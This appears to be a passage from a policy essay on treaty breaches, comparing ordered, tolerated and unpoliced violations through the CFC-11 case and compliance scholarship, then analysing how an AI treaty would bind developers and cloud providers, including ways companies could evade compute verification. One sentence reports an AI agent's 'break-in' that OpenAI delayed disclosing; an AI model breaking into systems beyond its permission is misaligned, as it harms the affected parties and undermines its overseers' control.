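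A more detailed method is to follow cases from one agency to the next and find where they stop. Bozçağa and Holland (2018), in *Enforcement Process Tracing*, did this for squatters in Colombia and building permits in Turkey, and compared the results with the statistical pattern they would expect without political interference. In Chinese trademark cases, for example, enforcement broke down at the transfer to the police, and agencies lost their fines when they transferred a case. This suggests that the agencies' own interests mattered more than instructions from Beijing. Foreign governments can rarely get the records this method requires, especially from a government that is hiding something.

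A small enforcement budget is, by itself, weak evidence that a government ordered a breach. The United States spent little on policing chip exports even though it wanted the ban to work. A government would look more suspicious if it cut the budget after learning of violations, told inspectors to stay away from certain sites, or turned down free equipment and training. Neglecting an easy and obvious check also counts against a government. For example, China could have started monitoring the 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride long before 2019.

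Measuring the gas itself would have taken longer, but money was very unlikely to be the main obstacle. China Daily reported that in 2019 China approved a fund of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for research on implementing the treaty. Monitoring had probably been a low priority because nobody expected CFC-11 to return, which is an ordinary failure of foresight. It would have been deliberate ignorance if officials had suspected a large problem and avoided measuring it because they feared the result.

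### A worked example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after seeing some evidence. That probability depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a government is suspected of ordering a breach, and the only alternative is an unpoliced breach. All the numbers here are invented. The starting chance that the breach was ordered is 20 per cent. A swift crackdown follows 30 per cent of ordered breaches and 70 per cent of unpoliced ones. Out of 100 such cases, the numbers would be as follows.

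| Invented cases | Ordered | Unpoliced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift crackdown | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| No swift crackdown | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If there is a crackdown, the case is one of the 62 in the first row, of which 6 are ordered:

6 ÷ 62 ≈ 10%

If there is none, it is one of the 38 in the second row, of which 14 are ordered:

14 ÷ 38 ≈ 37%

A crackdown thus halves the suspicion that the state ordered the breach, and the absence of one nearly doubles it, but neither is close to conclusive. Even without a crackdown, the breach is more likely to result from weak policing than from state orders, because breaches from weak policing were much more common to begin with.

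A cheating government can work out that crackdowns reassure foreigners, then raid a few workshops, fine their owners and keep the main plant running. The next table changes only one of the invented numbers, how often ordered breaches lead to a crackdown.

| Ordered breaches followed by a crackdown (invented) | Chance of an order after a crackdown | Chance of an order without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 37% |
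| 50% | 15% | 29% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 24% | 8% |

If cheating governments crack down 70 per cent of the time, they do so as often as honest ones, and the chance that a government is cheating stays at 20 per cent whether or not it cracks down. If cheats crack down more often than that, a crackdown slightly raises the chance. An observer who still assumed a rate of 30 per cent would be reassured by a crackdown for no reason.

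Evidence that is hard to fake is more reliable. A government that wants the banned product will not readily give it up just to look innocent. Suppose that independently measured output falls soon after a crackdown in 20 per cent of ordered breaches and 60 per cent of unpoliced ones (both figures are invented). A fall would then reduce the chance that the breach was ordered from 20 to about 8 per cent, even if the crackdown itself was no evidence either way. The measurements of CFC-11 over eastern China were valuable for this reason.

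But output can fall without policing. According to *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, from the American environmental group NRDC, the part of the global decline in CFC-11 that did not come from eastern China probably came from places that the monitoring stations do not cover. Some producers there may have stopped because of the publicity, without an inspection. A government that ordered a breach may also end it for good once others find out.

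The example leaves out tolerated breaches, which are harder to tell apart from unpoliced ones. A government that has long ignored a trade may suppress it quickly once it becomes embarrassing, so a crackdown fits toleration and weak policing about equally well. A crackdown, a prosecution and a drop in output may also all follow from a single decision, and an observer who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

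The starting chance is the hardest number to justify. A rival government that starts at 50 per cent (an invented figure) would still put the chance of an order at 30 per cent after the same crackdown that left the first observer at 10. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* uses similar methods to look for CFC production that countries have not reported. Scientists can check those estimates against measurements of the air, but they have no comparable way to measure a government's intentions.

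### Why both sides may misdescribe a breach

A government accused of breaching a treaty usually does better to say that its enforcement is weak than to admit that it intended the breach. In August 2018 China's environment ministry said it was not certain whether phased-out chemicals were still in the country, and that secret producers would be "very difficult to find", according to China Daily. This defence is most useful when the treaty requires only reasonable efforts. If the treaty requires a specific result, weak enforcement does not excuse a failure to achieve it, but the defence may still protect the government's reputation.

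Admitting weak enforcement is also embarrassing, so officials do not always use it consistently as a defense. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reports that ministry officials denied a regulatory vacuum and pointed to existing monitoring systems. Better monitoring would make it harder to explain how so much CFC-11 went undetected.

Accusers also have mixed motives. Eichensehr explains in a Hoover Institution essay that a state must attribute a wrongful act to another state before it can lawfully use force in self-defence or take countermeasures, which are responses to a breach that would otherwise be illegal. A government that wants to retaliate therefore has a reason to find that the other government ordered the act. It could instead rely on that government's failure to exercise due diligence, but a charge of negligence is unlikely to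 win as much support for retaliation.

A government that wants to keep trading with an accused state has an incentive to conclude that the state did not order the breach. In the ring magnet case, the State Department found no proof against senior Chinese officials. That finding may have been honest, but it also suited American business, so it should carry less weight than the same finding from a government with no commercial stake.

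Better technology has not removed this room for choice. Healey wrote in 2012 that tracing attacking machines rarely succeeded. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* says that the most advanced states no longer find this difficult. It says that establishing who is legally responsible is still hard, because attackers use deception and the law's few rules on attribution are open-ended.

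Campaign groups have interests of their own. Dai points out that many depend on members' contributions, which publicity helps to attract, and that they can single out particular offenders, whereas a treaty organisation would have to be comprehensive. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had evidence from 18 companies, called the illegal use of CFC-11 "a systemic problem, not isolated incidents" in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. Air measurements later showed that the problem was large, but a group that depends on exposing such problems would have been tempted to say so even if it had been small.

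Records written before a dispute are often more trustworthy because their writers had no foreign accusation to answer. Shandong's environment officials wrote about illegal production two years before foreign scientists reported the rise in emissions. They may have wanted a bigger budget or credit for their raids, but they were not trying to persuade other governments that Beijing was innocent.

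## Whether the two kinds of breach call for different responses

It seems fair to punish a government that orders a breach and to help one that cannot control its companies. But outsiders often don't know which kind of breach they face, so they also have to decide how to respond first when they are unsure. Scholars have disagreed about this since the 1990s. One school would normally start with help and persuasion, while the other expects ambitious treaties to fail without penalties.

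### The case for help and persuasion

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They assume that states tend to keep their promises, because following a settled rule saves officials effort, governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and officials feel bound by law. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this assumption or the opposite one, that states break treaties whenever it benefits them, but they prefer theirs because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance.

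If states mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than deliberate cheating, and Chayes and Chayes offer three. First, treaty language is often unclear. A 1972 treaty on missile defence required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed. Second, states may lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Third, industries take years to change, so a treaty's early years will include many failures that its drafters expected.

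Lack of capacity matters most for breaches by private firms. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a government can obey a test ban by not testing. A treaty that cuts sulphur emissions has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, technical knowledge and money. Even rich states can fail to control private firms. Inspectors in Iraq found that the country's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

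To address the causes of breaches, Chayes and Chayes propose better procedures for settling disputes over a treaty's meaning, technical and financial aid, and more openness about what each state is doing. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work, but would still allow coercion in egregious cases.

The three causes certainly exist, but it is less certain that they explain most breaches, because Chayes and Chayes rely on examples and "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" rather than a count. Governments may also pass off toleration as weakness, which would make weakness look more common to diplomats than it is. Some of the examples even count against this explanation. Japan, for instance, accepted a temporary ban on whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

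### Why good compliance may prove little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that one can infer much about enforcement from this. They compare treaties to the pieces a school orchestra chooses. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it now plays easier music. States likewise avoid treaties they expect to break, so a good record may only mean that the treaties require little.

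They call the missing factor depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The only deterrent is the threat that the other side will abandon the deal for a time. With their assumed payoffs, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the model gives a reason why deeper treaties need stronger penalties.

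Downs and colleagues also found violations that the three innocent causes could not explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious arms agreement of the 1920s, two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons each, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. These were government warships, so no private firm was to blame. In international fisheries, developed states could have monitored their own fishermen but saw little reason to do so while other countries' boats ignored the rules. Technical aid would not have solved this problem, because the states were tolerating violations they could have policed.

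Their argument has a weak step too, because depth is partly a matter of judgement when nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe appeared to make deep cuts with little enforcement, but Downs and colleagues question whether cuts like these were really deep, since the Soviet political system was disappearing. They may be right, but this reading also removes some of the most awkward counterexamples to their argument. They concede that new technology, changing prices and political transitions have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

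The ozone treaty supports their view, though unexpectedly the temptation to cheat grew more for firms than for the government as the treaty became more demanding. They class the original agreement as shallow because polluters were already prepared to cut CFCs. The phase-out later extended to CFC substitutes, and this helped tempt Chinese foam makers back to CFC-11.

Their model leaves out this difference because it treats each country as a single player that sets its own tariff. That describes ordered breaches well and tolerated ones fairly well. An unpoliced breach, usually what Putnam calls involuntary defection, involves no such government decision. The two schools are therefore partly describing different kinds of breach, and the practical question is how common each kind is.

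### Statistical tests of weakness and unwillingness

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 sets European countries national limits for four air pollutants, so compliance is easy to measure. Its language is clear, the parties have not disagreed about its meaning, and they had until 2010 to meet the limits. Unexpected events explain only a small part of the failures. Regressions across the parties also show no positive effect of political capacity on compliance, whether capacity is measured by income per head or by the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness. The three causes that Chayes and Chayes proposed therefore explain little of the noncompliance in this case.

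A wider dataset covers 176 national limits for 31 states under five European air pollution protocols. It measures compliance by how far each country's emissions ended up above or below its limit, as a percentage of that limit. Germany's emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2010, for example, were 23.4 per cent too high. After allowing for how large a cut each limit required, more capable states did worse. The World Bank's scale of capability runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, and Finland is roughly one point above Portugal. Each additional point went with emissions that were higher by 10.8 per cent of the limit. Countries that had promised larger cuts also tended to comply less, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

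These results do not show that a good civil service causes breaches. Most of the countries were at least moderately capable, so the data provide little evidence about very weak states, and they do not measure whether a government wanted to comply. Norway's case shows that a state can have the capacity to comply without the intention. Experts repeatedly warned its government that it would miss its limit for nitrogen oxides, and a 1999 study estimated that complying would cost a modest 200 to 300 million kroner a year. Ministers rejected strong measures for years while officials skilfully promoted oil and gas production, which raised emissions.

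Norway introduced a tax on nitrogen oxides in 2007, too late to meet the 2010 deadline. Kokkvoll Tveit (2018), in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines*, concluded that neither school explains much of this behaviour. Norway did not lack the capacity to comply, but a government that cared nothing for the treaty would hardly have imposed the tax. Until 2007, the government seems to have tolerated excess emissions because it valued something else more.

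Research on European Union law finds a larger role for capacity. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) used more than 6,300 violations to test three explanations, separately and then together: states are unwilling to comply, they are unable to, or they doubt the law's legitimacy. Powerful member states were the most likely to break the law, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Capacity also mattered among powerful states. Italy complied much less than the United Kingdom, which had similar political power but a far more efficient bureaucracy.

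These results may differ from the air pollution results because the rules require different things. Much European law requires administrative work, such as writing a directive into national law on time, and an inefficient ministry will do this badly even if nobody objects. Cutting emissions requires a government to impose costs on an industry. Börzel (2011), in *Policy Matters But How*, also found that power and capacity leave much of the variation unexplained, and that the type of policy and rule affects how often states violate the law and how long the violations last.

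These studies count the cases that the European Commission opened, so they miss breaches it did not notice or chose not to pursue. In the preface to *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) recalls that the individual cases in the Commission's annual reports did not add up to its published totals. The Commission then gave her data from its own files. The book uses political controversy, as well as power and capacity, to explain noncompliance, and finds that violations have declined since the EU completed its single market.

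In *What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance*, a study from Virginia Tech, practitioners overwhelmingly blamed governments for consulting too little among their own agencies, particularly while negotiating. Neither school stresses this cause. An environment ministry may promise something that customs officers or provincial inspectors know they cannot deliver. Aid or penalties can address the failure later, but it would be easier to consult those officials before signing.

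### What it takes to deter a firm

In an unpoliced breach, the first decision belongs to a firm. Suppose that a breach earns the firm 100, the fine is 500 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the examples below. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

500 × 5% = 25

The breach pays, because the firm comes out 75 ahead on average. To remove the gain, the expected fine has to reach 100, so the chance of detection has to reach 20 per cent:

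100 ÷ 500 = 20%

| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Average profit from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 75 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 125 | −25 |

The government could instead leave detection at 5 per cent and raise the fine to 2,000. But a small workshop may go bankrupt before it pays that much, and its owner can start again under another name. Confiscating the profit as well as the fine helps a little, because a firm that is caught then loses 600 and the necessary chance of detection falls to about 17 per cent.

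From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where inspectors could hardly measure it, and discharges were at least several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which officials can check in port. Nearly all tanker owners complied. Chayes and Chayes treat this as a success for better rules. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now detain ships without the right certificate, and that detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Both are right, since the new rules raised the chance of detection and the threat of detention raised the penalty.

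Foreign sanctions on a state affect a private firm less directly. Suppose other countries threaten a sanction that would cost the firm's government 400. The firm still expects to gain 100 and pay 25 in fines, so it continues its activity. The sanction changes the firm's behaviour only if the government responds by raising the chance of detection or the fine. A government that cares only about cost will do so if better policing costs less than the sanction and would end the threat.

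| Government | Cost of raising detection to 20% | Aid for policing | Threatened sanction | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 300 | 0 | 400 | Police the firms |
| Weak | 1,500 | 0 | 400 | Accept the sanction |
| Weak | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Weak | 1,500 | 1,200 | 400 | Police the firms |

The sanction alone makes the weak government poorer without affecting the firms. Aid alone fails because the government would still have to pay 300 for something it does not value. Using both works, provided the government can spend the aid only on policing. A weak government that wants to comply for its own reasons, the kind Chayes and Chayes have in mind, may need only the aid.

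Foreign governments can sometimes penalise the firm directly, as the United States did when it banned imports from the Chinese arms company NORINCO. Such a penalty adds to the fine and doesn't require help from the firm's own government. But it works only if foreign governments can identify the firm and the firm needs something from abroad, so it doesn't work against a hidden workshop that sells its products locally.

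### Holding states liable whatever their intent

A treaty could make a state liable for every breach on its territory, regardless of what its government knew or wanted. Under an obligation of result, intent is already irrelevant to whether a state has breached the treaty, and this rule would make it irrelevant to the consequences as well.

If a government must pay for breaches by private actors as well as its own, it saves money whenever it prevents one. It therefore has reason to look for the cheapest checks that work, and it usually knows better than foreigners what those are, whereas a government that only has to show reasonable effort may prefer inspections that look impressive abroad. It also gains nothing by keeping its inspectorate too small to find anything, because ignorance is no longer an excuse. Accusers can establish who must pay without a defector or a leaked order.

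The rule is also hard on weak states, which would have to pay for breaches they could not have prevented, using money they might have spent on inspectors. They might refuse to join. Chayes and Chayes point out that countries a treaty needs may reject stringent rules if they doubt they can comply, and that negotiators may then settle for looser ones.

Liability may also encourage governments to conceal breaches. Suppose a government discovers a breach that nobody abroad has noticed, and would have to pay 100 if it reported it. If foreigners have a 30 per cent chance of finding out anyway, silence costs 30 on average. The treaty could make reporting the less expensive choice by charging less than 30 for breaches that a government reports itself, by charging more than 333 for breaches it hides, or by improving outside monitoring. Without such a measure, liability may reduce reported breaches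 more than actual ones.

The objections are weaker if the treaty separates repair from punishment. Every state in breach would have to stop the conduct and help to repair the damage, with support from a common fund if it is poor. Further penalties would apply only if the government had ordered the breach, knowingly tolerated it or hidden it. Accusers would still have to argue about intent, but repair could begin before that dispute was settled.

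### Clarification, aid and then penalties

When the kind of breach is unclear, other states can start gently and become harsher if the conduct continues. They first ask the government for an explanation and settle what the treaty requires. They then offer money, equipment or training, as the ozone treaty's fund does, and set a deadline for a result that outsiders can measure. If the government misses the deadline without a good reason, they impose penalties.

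This sequence also provides evidence of whether a breach is deliberate. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar process, in which diplomats address each possible excuse in turn until only deliberate violations remain. A government that wants to stop its firms has reason to accept foreign inspectors and equipment, while one that benefits from the breach has reason to stall. The evidence is imperfect because a cheating government can accept aid to hide its intent, and an honest one can miss a deadline.

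One example is a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space, which the missile defence treaty allowed, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Argument helped leave the Soviet Union without a plausible excuse. But Washington had also linked the issue to progress on future arms agreements, so Moscow had something to lose by refusing.

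The last step in enforcement has to hurt a state more than delay benefits it. Börzel (2012) observed that Portugal tends to settle European cases early, whereas Italy and Belgium tend to hold out, even after the European Court of Justice has ruled against them twice. World trade rules were changed to shorten such delays. Under the old rules, an accused state could block a ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization set time limits for rulings and made permission to retaliate automatic unless the offender withdraws the measure or offers compensation.

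A fixed sequence of responses that starts with training gives a deliberate cheat some extra time, since it can continue the breach during each step. If there is already strong evidence that the state's leaders ordered the breach, other states have little reason to offer training first. The Soviet army, for example, could have closed its own anthrax plants without advice.

### When the harm cannot be undone

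Waiting makes sense when a mistaken accusation would be damaging and the harm from a few more months of the breach could be repaired. Suppose that halting a suspect activity for six months causes a loss of 50, and that letting it continue carries a 10 per cent chance of serious harm. If the harm could be repaired for 200, the expected loss from waiting is 20, so waiting is better. If the harm is permanent and amounts to 1,000, the expected loss is 100, so it is better to halt the activity at once, even though nine times out of ten no harm would have followed.

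Penalties and compensation are also less useful when nothing can restore what is lost. Germany won the LaGrand case after both brothers had been executed. A treaty on dangerous activities could let its members demand a temporary halt before anyone has established intent, as the International Court of Justice tried to delay Walter LaGrand's execution before deciding the case. The treaty could also provide for compensating the operator if the suspicion proves wrong.

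States already show less patience where they fear lasting damage. In the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into dropping plans for plants that could have extracted plutonium from used nuclear fuel, before either had built a weapon. When African elephant numbers fell alarmingly in the 1980s, the parties to the treaty on endangered species banned the ivory trade. The United States and several European countries then pressed Japan and Hong Kong not to use their legal right to opt out.

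The danger of permanent harm does not show whether a government ordered the breach, so it is a better reason for stopping the activity quickly than for punishing the state severely. If the government is behind the breach, it can order the activity to stop, and outside pressure should aim to make it do so. If the government has lost control of a private firm, threatening it will not help it find the site any sooner. The government may need foreign inspectors and equipment within days, long before an ordinary aid programme could supply them.

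## How an AI treaty could bind private developers and cloud providers

Governments would sign an AI treaty, but companies would do most of the work it regulates. Companies own most of the chips and data centres, train nearly all the leading models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined about 500 large systems and found that companies owned around 80 per cent of their total computing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China about 15 per cent. These national shares are rough, because the sample covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and Chinese owners often disclose little about their systems.

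Even fewer companies make the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three firms dominate the memory used with these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the leading AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers.

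The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, but their draft is still useful because it specifies what states would have to make companies do.

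### Bans on training and research

The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in arithmetical operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it at the site beforehand |
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |

The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about three times the permitted number of operations to train. A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models.

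Under Article IV, a state must not conduct a banned run or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. Article I goes further and requires each state to prohibit and prevent work towards superintelligence on its territory. This looks like an obligation of result, meaning that the state must succeed, but a court might disagree. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state only to use all means reasonably available to it. If a company trained a banned model in secret, its government could argue that it had met this standard. Drafters could exclude that defence by stating that a country is in breach whenever anyone on its territory exceeds the limit.

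Article II of the draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove the developer's intent. The presumption does not establish what the developer's government knew.

Article VIII bans research that would make powerful models much cheaper to train. States must stop private researchers from doing it, and must not fund, host or teach it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop its own part, so none could avoid responsibility by blaming the other two.

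Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency to penalise banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk companies. This would be hard to enact in the United States, where a ban on publishing research may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

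### Registering and monitoring chips

Article V requires each state to ensure that every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips is in a facility the state has declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find the clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and quantities, and serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

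The word "ensure" has the same weakness as "prevent". In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided that a state's duty to ensure that private contractors follow the rules requires best efforts. The duty does not make the state answer for every violation.

Companies could keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. For loose chips below the threshold, the draft requires only reasonable efforts to monitor sales and detect new clusters. New chips are easier to control because, under Article VI, monitors would track them from the factory to a declared site. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging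 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Article VII lets the coalition check how chips are being used, through inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and the operator's own declarations. If these methods can't rule out banned training, the operator must switch the chips off. A cloud provider therefore has a strong reason to make its data centre easy to check. But inspections of military and other sensitive sites would be less intrusive. A government that wanted to cheat could move a company's work to one of these sites, turning a private project into a breach ordered by the state.

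### Whistleblowers, inspections and penalties

Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers and others who report violations, along with their relatives. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and it requires states to offer them asylum. Retaliation violates the treaty, so a government would be responsible if a company fired someone for reporting. The scientists who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme had no such protection.

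A state may also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's approval. But approval requires consensus on an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. The United States or China could also veto any finding that a party has violated the treaty. The draft shares this flaw with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union could veto complaints.

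If the Council finds a violation, it may require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. Article XII also allows any party with credible evidence of a serious violation to act without the Council's prior approval. As a last resort, that party may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment.

None of these articles treats a company's breach differently from a state's. The company faces penalties at home, but the international consequences are the same whether its government ordered the training, ignored it or didn't know about it. A government that discovers a banned run must stop and report it, yet the draft provides no leniency for doing so. That gives an embarrassed government a reason to stop the run without reporting it.

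Article XII may still protect a cooperative government in practice. It requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and bombing a data centre would be hard to call necessary if the local police are willing to shut it down. The case for force then depends on whether the government will stop the company now, regardless of its earlier involvement. That makes sense for a danger that might be irreversible, but it leaves open how to penalise a government that cooperates only after being caught.

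### How many chips a banned run needs

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their top speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A company that wanted to finish in 30 days would need about 24 times as many:

16 × 730 ÷ 30 ≈ 390 chips

These would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A banned training run therefore fits into a site that inspectors might well miss. The run would not by itself produce superintelligence, since the limit is deliberately far below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous.

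Better training methods would make the problem worse. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 390 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 43 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 14 |

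After three years, the job would fit within the 16 chips that anyone may own without registering them, so the draft bans some research. That ban is also the part that a company could most easily break unnoticed, because a few people with ordinary computers may be enough to find a better method.

### What verification catches when the cheat is a company

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments will play a major role in AI development and that the main cheats will be well-resourced states. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since several small sites may be able to train one model together. Physical inspections could start at once, but most of the other methods need years of research. They leave a closer study of domestic regulation and of cheats with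 fewer resources to later work, though they expect many of their methods to apply there too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that should eventually work even against states determined to hide a violation. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. For now, cheats could probably get around the technical layers, but the methods that rely on people need little preparation.

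A system that can catch a state cheating will usually catch a company cheating on the same scale more easily, because a company has no secret police to silence its engineers and can't close an airport to inspectors. But companies can also cheat on a smaller scale than these proposals cover. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a 390-chip run falls outside their scope.

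| What the company does | Under the draft agreement | Under the six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a large banned model in a declared data centre | On-site inspectors should notice | Several layers should detect it |
| Hides a cluster of a few hundred chips | Depends on sales records, informants and luck | Too small for the system's scope |
| Spreads the work over several cloud providers | Detectable if someone combines the providers' records | Detectable if the total is large |
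| Develops a much cheaper training method | Banned, but hard to detect | Mostly outside the system's scope |

Accounting for computing time, which both verification papers discuss, illustrates the third case. A data centre shows what its chips did and how few chip-hours remain unexplained. The banned run above takes about 280,000 chip-hours (390 chips for 720 hours). Suppose that each of five providers has 70,000 unexplained chip-hours in a month, an invented figure. Each can truthfully show that its own unexplained hours are too few for a violation, but together they total 350,000, which is enough. Splitting a run across providers is technically awkward and slows it down, but a regulator who checks providers one at a time would miss it.

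Once a violation is detected, investigators must still decide whether the cloud provider or its customer was responsible and whether a government backed it, which Baker and colleagues list as a challenge. If a customer disguises banned training as permitted work, the provider may be a victim, may have been careless, or may have helped with the disguise. Records of who rented the chips, who paid and what checks the provider made would help to distinguish these cases, so a treaty should require providers to keep such records where customers cannot alter them.

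The government's role may become clearer when inspectors arrive. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate. If a company's guards turn inspectors away, the refusal is at first the company's. If the police then decline to get the inspectors in, the government is at least tolerating the breach, regardless of what it knew before the inspection.

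### Weak points in China and the United States

In *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators independent of politicians would license large models, shut down forbidden training and even dissolve companies. The plan has four weak points in China, each with a counterpart in the United States.

Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and cannot be independent in the way ControlAI intends. They tend to enforce AI rules in selective campaigns, and might overlook an under-reported training run by a company that mattered enough to the leadership. A more realistic model may be China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators within the state work alongside international inspectors. American regulators are also open to pressure. Baker and colleagues write that technology lobbyists appear to have dissuaded Congress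 from regulating by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The administration is also close to Nvidia. In November 2026 it supported Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, less than two weeks after he had resigned.

The second risk is that local officials may protect companies from inspectors. Chinese cities and provinces compete for AI companies and data centres, which bring growth and prestige. After China adopted a clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Illegal CFC-11 turned up in the same two provinces. US states also try to attract data centres, often with tax breaks. Congress can't order state officers to enforce a treaty, but it could send federal inspectors to the data centres, so this limit matters less than it did for consular notice.

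The third weak point is the companies. A Chinese developer might buy smuggled chips, or train several models below the limit and combine them into a stronger one. Internal controls may not stop this. The retailer Pinduoduo, for example, released an app that exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. Baker and colleagues report that leading AI companies in the United States have fallen short of promises to invest in safety and have suppressed whistleblowers. OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about its agent's break-in.

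Finally, a government may change its mind. China has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips than it will once it can make enough of its own. The United States may see little reason to give up a lead that Scher and colleagues put at around six months in 2025. American policy also changes with elections. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule for chips never took effect because the next administration abandoned it.

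### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. They argue that China takes the benefits of its trade agreements and uses state power to avoid the burdens. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to an AI treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

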